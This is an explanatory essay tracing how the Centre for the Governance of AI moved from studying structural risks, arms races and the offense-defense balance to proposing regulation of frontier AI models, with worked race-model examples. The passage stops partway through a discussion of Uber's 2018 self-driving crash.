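# How the Centre for the Governance of AI moved from structural-risk research to proposals for regulating frontier models

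## What is GovAI, and what change is said to have taken place?

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a nonprofit research organisation with offices in London and Washington, DC. Its researchers study how governments and companies should handle advances in artificial intelligence. It also trains people for careers in the field and advises officials and AI companies. It began as a small academic group around the political scientist Allan Dafoe, first at Yale and then at Oxford. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), GovAI had 40 full-time staff by the end of 2025 and spent $11.9 million that year, nearly double its 2024 spending.

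*AI Governance* (Dafoe 2022), the opening chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, defined AI governance as the norms and institutions that shape how people build and deploy AI, together with the policy work and research aimed at making it go well. The definition covers both a treaty between states and a company's internal rule about when to release a product. GovAI has worked at both ends of that range, and the question is how far its emphasis shifted from one end towards the other.

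### Origins and dates

Accounts date GovAI's founding to 2016, 2017 or 2018, and a group was formed in each of those years. The Global Politics of AI Research Group formed at Yale in 2016, and the Governance of AI Program followed at Oxford in 2017. GovAI describes both as predecessors on its About page, and says Dafoe founded GovAI itself in 2018 inside Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large-scale risks to humanity. The names seem to have been unsettled for a while. At a 2017 conference in Boston where Dafoe spoke, the host introduced him as a Yale professor who was helping the Oxford institute build an "AI Politics and Policy Group".

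Documents from the time support 2018 as the founding date. In its annual report for that year, GovAI announced that the team, then five full-time researchers, was now the "Center for the Governance of AI". More recently, GovAI has preferred 2016, describing itself as "Founded in 2016, at Yale University" when it announced a permanent Washington office (GovAI, 2026). The dates can both be right if the research began in 2016 and the institute in 2018. The better date for the institute is 2018, because its name and published research agenda both date from that year.

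GovAI became independent in two steps, which may be why some online summaries misdate its independence. It left Oxford University in 2021, as Dafoe was taking a senior post at the AI company DeepMind; the EA Forum entry *Centre for the Governance of AI* gives the month as June. For some time afterwards it still had a fiscal sponsor, a charity that legally houses a project and runs much of its administration. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) records the end of Effective Ventures' sponsorship and the creation of separate American and British entities with their own boards. GovAI could therefore call 2025 its "first full year as an independent organization".

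GovAI's best-known regulatory proposals, from 2023, did not come out of a university institute, although that phrase, taken at face value, implies that they did. Still, the 2021 break was partial at first. In its relaunch announcement, GovAI said it would stay in the same Oxford building as the Future of Humanity Institute, and its new acting director, Ben Garfinkel, was still a research fellow there.

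### The people who recur

Garfinkel was a founding member of the Yale group and is now GovAI's executive director. His research has covered the security implications of AI and the causes of war. Dafoe stayed on as president after the relaunch and sat on the advisory board until 2024. He now works on strategy and governance at Google DeepMind and remains a GovAI affiliate. The publications on GovAI's *Allan Dafoe* page are still mostly about international relations, including papers on coercion, reputations for resolve and the balance between offence and defence.

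Six other people appear repeatedly in this history:

- Remco Zwetsloot compiled GovAI's 2018 syllabus on AI and international security, and in 2019 wrote with Dafoe the essay that helped to define structural risk.
- Markus Anderljung joined as a project manager in 2018, later directed GovAI's policy research, and is the first-named author of the 2023 paper on frontier AI regulation.
- Jonas Schuett is a lawyer who works on how AI companies manage risk; he now goes by Jonas Freund, the name on GovAI's *Jonas Freund* page.
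- Robert Trager leads GovAI's work on international governance and also co-directs a university group, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.
- Lennart Heim specialises in the governance of computing power, and left GovAI's staff for the American research organisation RAND.
- Anton Korinek is an economist who led GovAI's work on the economics of AI after the relaunch.

After GovAI left Oxford, Anderljung introduced its policy team in *Announcing the GovAI Policy Team*. Schuett and Heim were the team's first two members. By November 2026, GovAI's *Team* page no longer listed Korinek or Zwetsloot.

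### The claim

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is an institute that set out to study how AI changes politics, war and the economy. By 2023 it had become best known for proposals to regulate the few companies that build the most capable AI models, and this is the shift it is said to have made.

Several early sources support this account of the starting point. In a talk from his Yale period, which Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation advertised as *Governing the AI Revolution*, Dafoe proposed to study who the relevant actors are, what problems of conflict and cooperation they will face, and how they might escape an international arms race. Wiblin and Harris (2018), introducing a podcast interview with Dafoe about AI and global politics, stressed that his concern did not depend on machines that outthink people in every field. GovAI's output in 2018 included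 Jeffrey Ding's report on China's AI strategy and a manuscript in which Garfinkel and Dafoe modelled how the balance between attack and defence shifts as both sides invest more in a conflict.

The claim that GovAI moved to regulatory proposals rests largely on one paper, *Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety* (2023), by Anderljung and 23 co-authors. *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed an initial set of safety standards and considered licences for developers. In its *Annual Report 2023* (2024), GovAI describes the paper as one of the earliest and most thorough cases for regulating the most capable systems, and notes that witnesses cited it in testimony to both houses of the US Congress. GovAI says that "several of our researchers" took part, but many of the co-authors worked elsewhere. The co-authors included Korinek, Schuett and Trager, so some of the people who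 worked on economics and strategic modelling at GovAI also contributed to the regulatory proposals.

GovAI has mostly described continuity. At the relaunch it said that its core research would "remain largely the same", and in the 2023 report Garfinkel said the organisation had been preparing for years for the surge of official interest. However, a GovAI representative partly acknowledged a change in the comments below the post announcing its departure from Oxford. Replying to a reader who asked about regulation, the representative wrote that most of the work to date had been "fairly foundational", and that the previous year or two had brought more research with concrete advice for policymakers. That would put the start of the shift before the 2023 paper, and perhaps before the departure from Oxford.

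The contrast may also be less sharp than claimed. In 2018 GovAI and its host institute did most of the work on *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report about people who use AI to cause harm, a subject far from great-power politics. In 2023 Korinek co-wrote a paper on market concentration, and GovAI hired Sam Manning, its first staff researcher on the effects of automation on labour. GovAI's About page now describes security threats from general-purpose AI as the central focus of its research, but also lists unemployment, inequality, privacy and unaccountable corporate decisions.

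### The terms of the 2023 proposals

A *foundation model* is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that people can then adapt to many tasks. The same model may draft a letter, write software and answer questions about chemistry. This breadth makes the model hard to regulate by its purpose, the way a government might regulate a medical device. In the 2023 paper, a *frontier AI model* is a highly capable foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety.

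Training such a model takes a great deal of *compute*, the computing power a developer uses to train or run a model. Researchers often count it in arithmetic operations. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Heim and colleagues explained why compute is of practical interest to regulators. As GovAI summarises the argument, outsiders can detect large amounts of compute, measure them and deny access to them, and very few firms supply the necessary hardware. Data and algorithms are much harder to control because anyone can copy them. They also warned that careless controls on compute could damage privacy, impose economic costs and concentrate power.

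An *evaluation* is a test of a model. The most important kind in this history is the dangerous-capability evaluation, which checks whether a model can do things that would enable severe harm, such as helping someone make a weapon. An evaluation only provides information, so someone still has to decide how to respond to a bad result.

A *safety standard* sets out what a developer should do, such as which tests to run and which results should stop a release. Some standards are more exact than others. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), by Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, contrasts a broad principle, that AI systems should be safe and secure, with a specific rule that names the protocol a developer must follow when testing for dangerous capabilities. Companies may adopt standards voluntarily or be required by law to follow them.

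A *licence* is a regulator's permission, which a developer must obtain before it trains or releases certain models. Under an enforceable standard, a company can go ahead without permission, and the authorities can penalise it if they find a breach. Licensing is more demanding, since the company must wait for approval, as a drug maker does before it sells a new medicine. The 2023 paper considered both approaches.

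### Why the description of a risk matters

In the 2023 proposals, evaluations, standards and licences all apply to a developer or its model, so they suit dangers that come from the model itself. For example, if a model could teach a novice to make a pathogen, an evaluation can reveal the problem, a standard can require the developer to fix it, and a licensing authority can block the model's release until the developer does.

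Suppose instead that two states are rushing AI into their armed forces because each fears the other will do so first. Even if every system on both sides passed its evaluations, the pressure to rush would remain. This is roughly what Dafoe and Zwetsloot meant by structural risk, a danger that comes from the incentives and circumstances around the technology. The obvious remedies are also different, and include agreements between the rivals and ways for each to check on the other. An official who has heard only the first description of the problem has little reason to look for these remedies.

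People in GovAI's early network had made a general version of this point. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018), by Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Cedervall Lauta and Matthijs Maas, argues that researchers who concentrate on the discrete causes of existential catastrophe frame the problem too narrowly, and that what makes societies vulnerable deserves equal attention. In GovAI's summary, the narrower focus risks "prematurely curtailing the spectrum of policy responses considered". The argument is conceptual and concerns existential risk in general, so it does not show whether GovAI's later choice of subject narrowed any government's thinking. But it makes the concern reasonable to raise, and it came from people whose work GovAI promoted as its own.

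### Timeline, 2016 to 2026

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2016 | The Global Politics of AI Research Group forms at Yale. |
| 2017 | The Governance of AI Program starts at Oxford. |
| 2018 | Dafoe founds GovAI inside the Future of Humanity Institute and publishes its research agenda. |
| 2019 | Zwetsloot and Dafoe publish their essay on structural risk. |
| 2021 | GovAI leaves Oxford University and becomes an independent nonprofit. |
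| 2022 | GovAI sends comments on AI policy to US federal agencies. |
| 2023 | Anderljung and co-authors publish *Frontier AI Regulation*. Britain hosts the first global AI Safety Summit, where GovAI offers remarks. |
| 2024 | GovAI separates from Effective Ventures, and Dafoe leaves its board. Anderljung becomes a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. |
| 2025 | GovAI moves its British office from Oxford to London in April and starts its first Washington fellowship in October. |
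| 2026 | GovAI announces a permanent Washington office on 13 November, with plans to expand its US policy research team from five people to dozens. |

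## What did the 2018 research agenda ask, and what research followed?

GovAI's founding document is *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*, which Dafoe first drafted in July 2017 and published in August 2018. Its 53 pages consist mostly of questions. Dafoe meant it to orient new researchers, and warned them not to expect strong advice about which question to take up first.

To explain why the field was needed, Dafoe described a hypothetical in which a leading AI lab concludes that, with a big push, it could develop superhuman abilities within 6 to 24 months in areas such as cyber-operations, persuasion or AI research itself. He asked what the lab should do, how governments should respond, and what would keep firms and countries from racing each other dangerously. He defined the governance problem as preparing for this scenario and for the other high-stakes effects of advanced AI. The 2018 agenda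 therefore already considered what a single frontier developer should do, although most of the questions that followed were about the world outside the lab.

### Three clusters of questions

Dafoe sorted the questions into three clusters and compared the whole task to building a new city. The first cluster, the *technical landscape*, covers what AI systems could become able to do, how quickly, and how hard it will be to make them safe. In the city comparison, it corresponds to the price and strength of steel.

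The second cluster, *AI politics*, corresponds to the quarrels between developers, residents and businesses. It covers surveillance, unemployment, industrial policy and war. Dafoe suggested that international security might be the most important part, and asked under what circumstances a state would take control of AI research, what could start an international race, and how countries might escape one.

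The third cluster, *AI ideal governance*, is about what system for governing AI countries would choose to build if they could cooperate well enough. Dafoe thought a clear and appealing answer would itself make cooperation easier. He described this cluster as the least developed, both in the agenda and among the people working on AI governance.

### Extreme risks and their sources

The agenda concentrates on extreme risks, though Dafoe said this did not necessarily mean that such risks were likely or that they mattered most. He gave the reasons for this focus as partly that markets are less likely to deal with extreme risks and early warning of them is more valuable, and partly that the agenda's readers included many people in the effective altruism movement who already gave priority to extreme stakes.

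Dafoe named four sources of catastrophe:

- **Robust totalitarianism.** Lie detection, ubiquitous sensors and autonomous weapons could move power from the public to leaders. A dictator with autonomous weapons would no longer need soldiers' consent to repress people, and that need has historically been a check on dictators.
- **Great-power war.** AI could give one side a large advantage from striking first, or speed up a crisis until people could no longer manage it.
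- **Misaligned superhuman AI.** Developers could build systems that outperform people across the board and do not share human values. Dafoe thought this risk much greater if labs and countries were racing, because safety work takes time and resources.
- **Value erosion from competition.** Even a world that escaped the other three dangers could lose what it cares about gradually, if everyone repeatedly had to choose between their values and staying competitive.

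Only the third of these is mainly a danger from a particular AI system, and even there Dafoe said the size of the risk depended on competition. He treated all four as what economists call negative externalities, meaning harms that fall on people other than those who cause them. He concluded that the right institutions were "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with them. The agenda contains little argument for this strong claim.

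### The safety production function

In economics, a production function relates inputs to output. Dafoe's *safety production function* relates the safety of the finished system to inputs such as money, talent, compute, testing time and norms that encourage staff to report risks. Researchers would need to find out how much each input adds to safety, and whether developers must devote resources to safety early or late in a project.

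Dafoe listed several views on how much it would cost to prevent catastrophe with high reliability, including "we don't know". If a system cost $1 billion to develop, the additional cost would be $10 million to $100 million (1% to 10%) on the easy view, $100 million to $1 billion on the medium view, and more than $1 billion on the hard view. Dafoe compared the hard case to building a moon rocket without ever having done a test launch.

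How hard governance will be depends on how much performance developers must give up for safety and how much a small edge in performance is worth. Developers can be careful, and ordinary institutions will probably cope, if safety reduces performance only a little and a slightly weaker system earns almost as much as the best one. But if safety reduces performance a lot and most of the reward goes to whoever is ahead, any developer that gives up performance for safety risks losing that reward to a rival that does not. Dafoe expected this second situation to need "more extreme solutions".

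A key question is whether there will be warnings. If companies have poor incentives, a few accidents might improve them, as customers, courts and regulators respond. Dafoe pointed out in a footnote that this assumes the world will have accidents it can recover from before any that it cannot. The worst combination is a technology that gives no such warnings and needs most of its safety work after the system exists.

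### Regulation in the agenda

The agenda already contained regulatory ideas, some of them more drastic than anything in the 2023 paper. Under the heading of avoiding or ending a race, Dafoe described four models of control by a third party, in order of increasing strength:

1. An international safety agency establishes and administers standards.
2. An agency like the World Trade Organization or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also checks compliance and rules on breaches, after which states may impose sanctions.
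3. An institution has enough power to enforce the rules itself.
4. An "Atomic Development Authority", a name from early plans for nuclear energy, holds the dangerous technology itself and has a monopoly on it, outside the control of the great powers.

Dafoe called the first model "almost certainly worth pursuing and feasible", because rivals need a shared understanding of what counts as compliance before they can hold each other to commitments. He also wrote in the agenda that safety might require centralised control over AI development, or extensive surveillance of AI projects with the ability to shut them down. He added that the value of whistleblower protections and technical checks on systems would depend on how hard the safety problem is.

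GovAI's interest in safety standards therefore predates 2023, but the purpose of the standards was different. The 2018 agenda treated them as a tool for keeping peace between racing powers and contained little about what a national regulator should demand of a company. When Dafoe discussed domestic regulation, under the topic of public opinion, one of his concerns was that a public reaction might produce "overly reactive policy and regulation".

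Dafoe was also fairly pessimistic about the prospects for an international deal. He thought AI looked worse than other fields on four of six conditions that make cooperation more likely: agreement about what a deal should contain, ease of checking compliance, safety from being cheated, and weak incentives to cheat. He saw some hope in the relationship between China and the West, which was fairly cooperative by the standards of past arms races. That judgement was out of date by 2022, when the United States was restricting semiconductor exports to China to keep the chips out of its weapons programmes.

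### Misuse, attack and defence

The early programme covered misuse and accidents as well as structural risks. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposed ways to forecast, prevent and mitigate misuse. GovAI reported that more than 50 outlets covered the report. The agenda has several pages on accidents and only a paragraph on what Dafoe called "AI systemic risks".

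One of the agenda's questions about international security was whether AI will favour attackers or defenders. Scholars had usually expressed the balance between the two as a fixed ratio: if an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences, the balance is 3 to 1. This assumes that the ratio stays the same when both sides double their spending. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) built simple mathematical models to see whether it does.

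In one model of the search for software vulnerabilities, more effort on both sides first helps the attacker and later helps the defender. Suppose a system has 10 vulnerabilities, and the attacker and defender each find a random selection. The attacker can use only those that the defender has missed. If each finds 2, the attacker can expect 2 × 8/10, or 1.6 usable vulnerabilities. If each finds 5, the figure rises to 2.5. If each finds 8, it falls back to 1.6, and if each finds all 10, it is zero.

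Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasion, where a defender must spread its army along a front while the attacker concentrates on a few weak points. Suppose the front has ten points where the attacker might strike, one unit is the largest force that can usefully fight at a single point, and each unit of defenders can stop two units of attackers. When each army has 1 unit, 0.8 units of attackers get through. With 2 units each, 1.2 get through, and with 5 units each, none do, because the defender can hold the whole front.

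The pattern depends on the defender eventually being able to cover every gap, which is probably not possible in missile defence. If an attacker fires 10 missiles at a defender with 10 interceptors, and each interceptor stops its target 70% of the time, 3 missiles get through on average. With 100 on each side, 30 get through. Packing interceptors densely enough to stop every missile seems impractical because they would interfere with one another. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought defence against drone swarms might follow the pattern, but they were far from certain.

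AI tools that automate the search for vulnerabilities may therefore help attackers at first and defenders in the long run. Defenders also benefit throughout if both sides use similar tools, because the two sides will then tend to find the same flaws. The main model assumes that nobody adds new vulnerabilities in the meantime, and the long-run result holds only if defenders find flaws faster than programmers create them.

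Garfinkel and Dafoe drew no conclusion about what this means for peace, because scholars disagree about whether an advantage for attackers makes war more likely. In *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024) later modelled two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. States did best when defence had a large advantage. They did worst when attackers had a moderate advantage, because they had to spend heavily on arms to deter attack. A large advantage for attackers made war likely, but the wars tended to be shorter and less costly.

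### Strategic assets and the lesson of electricity

Governments often call a technology "strategic" without saying what they mean. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2020) proposed a rough formula for how strategic an asset is. It multiplies the asset's importance to the economy or the military, the size of its externalities, and how far those externalities help one nation at the expense of its rivals. Externalities here are the effects that firms and individual military services have no reason to take into account.

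Because the factors are multiplied together, an asset that scores low on any one of them is not very strategic. Basic medical research scores low because its benefits spread to rivals. Even nuclear weapons may score low, since states already take full account of their value.

Ding and Dafoe described three ways in which an asset can call for the state's attention:

| Logic | Why firms or military services fall short | Example |
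|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | Entry is very costly and early leaders keep their advantage | Aircraft engines since 1945 |
| Infrastructure | Benefits spread across the economy, so no investor captures them all | Railways, 1850–1890 |
| Dependency | Supply is concentrated and a rival could cut it off | Nitrates for German explosives in the First World War |

They then applied the scheme to the rivalry between the United States and Japan in the late 1980s and concluded that American officials had repeatedly misidentified which technologies were strategic.

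According to the summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021), the infrastructure logic applied strongly to AI, while the cumulative logic applied weakly because barriers to entry were low. A dependency might emerge if the United States could restrict China's access to computing power. The claim about low barriers looks dated for frontier models, which need a lot of compute. The claim about dependency has held up better, and Ding and Dafoe had already listed integrated circuits as an example of the dependency logic.

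In a companion paper, *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) examined how a technology as broad as electricity changes the balance of military power. They argued that researchers had treated AI too much like a single weapon. They expected a *general-purpose technology*, one that keeps improving and has uses almost everywhere, to affect armed forces broadly, slowly and partly through the productivity of civilian industry. They therefore expected it to favour countries with a strong industrial base in the technology, whereas earlier writers had expected such technologies to spread quickly and help weaker powers catch up.

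The evidence was a historical case study of how Russia and Britain adopted electricity. Russia's forces pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but Russia failed to take full advantage of electricity, while Britain was among the leaders. Ding and Dafoe attributed the gap to Russia's weak electrical industry, which did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until 1930. They also compared how the two countries adopted submarines, a narrower technology, to separate the effect of general-purpose technology from other weaknesses in the Russian military. The design is sensible, but two countries and one general-purpose technology cannot establish a general law, and AI may spread faster than power stations did.

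Neither paper included next steps for governments. Ding and Dafoe said the strategic-assets framework served a "diagnostic function", which fits GovAI's later admission that much of its early work was foundational.

### Two proposals for cooperation, one old and one new

The agenda asked what could be learned from the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to place nuclear technology under international control. Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe took up the question in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), a history of the years 1944 to 1951. They found that a radical scheme can win broad support when people face an existentially dangerous technology, but that the support may be shallow or cynical. Secrecy was important and perhaps harmful, and technical experts needed political skill to have much influence. Policymaking looked more like muddling through than grand strategy.

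These findings are directly relevant to the strongest of the agenda's four models, which was named after the same episode. They suggest that governments might propose such an authority and still fail to create it. It is less clear how well the comparison applies to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) explains that researchers find it compelling as a precedent for a technology that forced radical changes in strategy under grave global risk. It also notes the objection that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is a general-purpose technology.

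The second proposal was aimed at companies. Dafoe had suggested in the agenda that people might agree more easily to share future wealth while nobody yet knew who would own it. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, turned this idea into a possible legal commitment. An AI firm would promise in advance to donate a significant part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them. Signing costs a firm little while such profits seem remote. GovAI was therefore designing commitments for AI developers three years before *Frontier AI Regulation*, although this one concerned who benefits from AI and would not have made any system safer.

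### Is a close race more dangerous?

Dafoe described large gains from being ahead as the defining feature of a technology race, and said they give the racers strong reasons to sacrifice safety and other values. Dafoe called it "a plausible and important proposition" that races become more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks, and asked whether it was robust. If it is, leaders have an argument for secrecy, since openness helps rivals catch up. A footnote cited a possible counterexample, a 2004 model by Johannes Hörner in which a race is most intense when the racers are far apart.

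An example with invented numbers shows why the proposition is attractive. Two developers each choose between speed and caution. Winning is worth 100 points, losing 40, and a disaster leaves both with 0. Speed improves a developer's chance of winning but raises the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, or by 20 if the developer is behind and understands the technology less well.

In the first case, the two developers are level. If no disaster occurs, each wins half the time when both make the same choice, and a developer that rushes alone wins 90% of the time.

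| | Rival is cautious | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Caution** | 70 points | 41.4 points |
| **Speed** | 84.6 points | 56 points |

Each figure is the number of points a developer can expect on average. For example, a developer that rushes alone has a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. If it does, it can expect 94 points (90% of 100 plus 10% of 40), so its overall average is 84.6. Each developer can expect more points from rushing whatever its rival does, so both rush. They then run a 20% risk of disaster and expect 56 points each, compared with 70 if both had been cautious.

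Now suppose one developer has a wide lead and wins 95% of the time if both make the same choice. The follower could raise its chance of winning only from 5% to 10% by rushing alone. Caution is worth 43 points to the follower and rushing is worth 36.8, so it stays cautious. The leader is already almost sure to win, so it has no reason to rush either. The risk of disaster is therefore zero, as the proposition implies.

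The pattern does not hold when the lead is moderate. In this example, the leader wins 70% of the time when both make the same choice and 95% when only it rushes, while the follower wins 70% of the time when only it rushes. If the leader is cautious, the follower can expect 58 points from caution and 65.6 from rushing, so it rushes. The leader then does better by rushing too, with 57.4 points instead of 46.4, and neither gains by going back to caution. The risk of disaster is 30%, higher than when the two were level.

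The result also depends on how much the rivals mind losing:

| Points for losing | Risk when level | Risk with a moderate lead | Risk with a wide lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20% | 30% | 0% |
| 70 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 80 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the middle row, the follower no longer thinks the gamble is worthwhile, and only the level race is dangerous. Narrowing a lead can therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on how large the lead is at the start and how bitter the race is.

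### What the later models found

In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe reached a similar conclusion with a much fuller model, which they had presented to political scientists in 2021. In the model, two states compete over a military technology, and their knowledge grows by chance from one period to the next. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying a more powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the rival as well. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely.

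They used *enmity* to mean how bad losing is, on a scale where a disaster is 1. The three rows of the table above correspond to enmity of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Their main result depends on enmity multiplied by the performance of the laggard's less advanced technology. When this product is very low, nobody takes a risk. When it is somewhat higher, the laggard takes risks only once it has caught up, so a tie is more dangerous than a gap. Above a further threshold, the laggard takes risks while still behind, and a gap becomes more dangerous.

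Stafford and colleagues compared this to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are far behind give up, and those who are level avoid cheating if they are likely to be caught. A runner who is only somewhat behind can still win, but only by cheating.

Their other main finding is that safety research can raise the total risk, because states that had held back may deploy a dangerous technology once it is somewhat safer. In one worked case with enmity of 0.3, both states always deployed their most powerful version if each attempt carried less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Between about 17% and 20% the laggard held back, and above 20% the leader did too. Cutting the risk per attempt from 21% to 16% would therefore make the race more dangerous overall. The effect is weaker between bitter enemies, who may already be deploying the riskiest version.

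This result is a problem for anyone who hopes to reduce danger by improving one system at a time, but it has limits. The model has no regulator to bind both sides, and it covers only cases in which each state would rather lose than suffer the disaster. The main analysis also assumes that the states settle on the safest equilibrium. Stafford and colleagues warned against using the result to argue for helping laggards catch up, and thought that reducing enmity might work better. In their model, lower enmity never increases the risk.

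Later research has not settled whether close or unequal races are more dangerous. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled what happens when states learn how capable their rivals are. In their model, states that discover they are far apart compete less, while those that discover they are close cut safety drastically, much as Dafoe had conjectured. Races are also usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of victory.

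An experiment has since given some support to the idea of the frustrated laggard. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race, choosing between safe and unsafe development. Participants who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and players also responded to their opponent's last move. Players in a game are a weak guide to how governments or large companies would behave, but the result suggests that the mechanism is more than a product of the model's assumptions.

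If the size of the gap matters this much, states might bargain over it. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) modelled a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer, since both sides can have reason to keep it. But when the rewards for coming first are high, it can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals falls within certain sizes.

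## What is a structural risk, and does the category hold up?

In the races that Stafford, Trager and Dafoe modelled, each state takes risks because of its rival's position, and much of that pressure would remain even if one state had a more careful leader. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) proposed a "structural perspective" on such dangers, and people soon began to speak of *structural risks*. The term is still used, but those who use it disagree about what it covers.

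### From "systemic" to "structural"

The idea first appears in the 2018 agenda's section on AI safety, where Dafoe contrasted two ways of framing a danger. *Accident risks* arise from a single, deliberately designed AI system. *AI systemic risks* can emerge from "a system of competing and cooperating agents", and new forms of AI can amplify them. His one example was inadvertent nuclear war. AI might change the facts underlying nuclear strategy faster than governments could develop the understandings, norms and institutions to compensate. War could then follow without anyone misusing AI or any AI system having an accident.

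Dafoe called this framing relatively neglected, and its boundary with accidents was already blurred. Two pages earlier, he had discussed the "flash crash" of 2010 as a kind of accident. Automated trading algorithms made some 20,000 erroneous trades, and American markets suddenly lost about a trillion dollars in value. The harm came from fast, tightly coupled systems interacting, so it also seems systemic.

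Dafoe meant a risk that arises between agents, but "systemic risk" now has a different meaning in European law. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the EU AI Act links the term mainly to a model's advanced capabilities, with compute as the rough measure.

### The 2019 argument

The 2019 article appeared in *Lawfare*, an online publication, and GovAI lists it among its own research. It was short and aimed at policymakers. Most analysts at the time sorted AI risks into accidents and misuse, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to add to that scheme without replacing it. Their argument has four steps:

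1. People who think in terms of accidents and misuse tend to look only at the last step before the harm, meaning the person who misused the technology or the system that malfunctioned.
2. They therefore look for remedies at the same point, such as ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for culprits.
3. In many situations the chain of causes is much longer, and the level of risk would stay about the same if one agent behaved differently.
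4. Policymakers should therefore also act on the incentives and circumstances that push people towards risky choices, which usually means changing many people's behaviour together.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared it to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

Suppose ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is about 65%. If one developer became perfectly careful, that would fall only to 61%, while a change in incentives that halved the danger at all ten would lower it to 40%. With only two developers, perfect caution at one cuts the chance from 19% to 10%. The case for focusing on incentives is therefore weaker where a handful of companies create most of the danger, as may be true of frontier AI. But these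 figures assume that the other developers carry on as before, and much of the gain from caution disappears if a careful company loses its place to a reckless one.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the influence between AI and its surroundings runs in both directions:

| Direction | How the harm comes about | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on structure | AI changes the situation so that even competent, well-meaning people feel pressure to make costly or risky choices | Vulnerable nuclear forces, pre-emptive hacking, monopolies, displaced workers, loss of privacy |
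| Structure's effect on AI | Existing pressures lead people to build or use AI dangerously | Uber's disabled brakes, autonomous weapons that a state adopts because its enemy has them |

They also suggested asking, for any new technology, whether it makes defensive preparations hard to tell from offensive ones, spreads easily to other people, increases misunderstanding, forces a choice between safety and performance, or makes competition look more like winner-take-all.

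Within a country, governments can alter such pressures through regulation and legal liability, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe counted as structural interventions. No higher authority can do this between states, and rival states face much the same obstacles to a deal that Dafoe had listed in the agenda. The two cited the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol as evidence that countries sometimes overcome these obstacles. Many social scientists and historians study how bad outcomes come about without anyone intending them, so Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted them to join the engineers and ethicists already working on AI policy.

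The article contains no estimate of how many AI risks pass the one-agent test in the third step. Its evidence is a set of cases, some of which hold up better than others.

### Railways in 1914

Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the First World War to show that a technology can do great harm while working as its designers intended. On one well-known interpretation, interlocking railway schedules forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Ham's *War by train timetable* summarises the historian A. J. P. Taylor's version, in which the timetables "imposed" war on Europe's statesmen because if one country sent out its trains, its enemy would respond by sending out its own.

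If Taylor was right, the test has a clear result, because a more prudent minister in any one capital would have faced the same timetable and the same fear of being late. Other historians have doubts, and a scholarly forum from H-Diplo/ISSF (2017) treats "war by timetable" as a disputed question. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, governments kept a good deal of political control. In the last days of the crisis they gave up some of the military advantages of a sudden strike to present the war as defensive, and the French president insisted on keeping troops ten kilometres behind the border. If leaders could do that, a different decision by one of them might have mattered a lot.

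Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged the debate, and their general argument does not depend on Taylor. But the case shows that the test is hard to apply, because it requires knowing what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. Historians have not settled that question about 1914 after a century of work, and it will be harder to answer for a technology whose effects lie in the future.

### Nuclear forces

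A *second-strike capability* is a state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. It deters attack only if some weapons would survive, so states hide them or put them in hardened shelters. Zwetsloot and Dafoe reported that some analysts worried AI could help a state find an enemy's missiles and submarines by collecting and processing data better. In a crisis, a state that feared for its weapons would then feel pressure to escalate first, even if its aims were purely defensive, and the fighting that followed might not involve AI.

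Here a calmer leader in the frightened state would help somewhat, but that state's weapons would still be exposed. The other state could remove most of the danger on its own if it gave up its ability to track those weapons and could prove that it had. But it would have to surrender a military advantage, and its rival would struggle to confirm that it had done so. The risk is structural because neither state has good reason to take the step that would end it.

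The authors said it remained to be seen how plausible the scenario was. It still fits the category best of their three cases, because it could happen without a malfunction or anyone acting maliciously.

### Uber's crash

On 18 March 2018 a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the braking off. They feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

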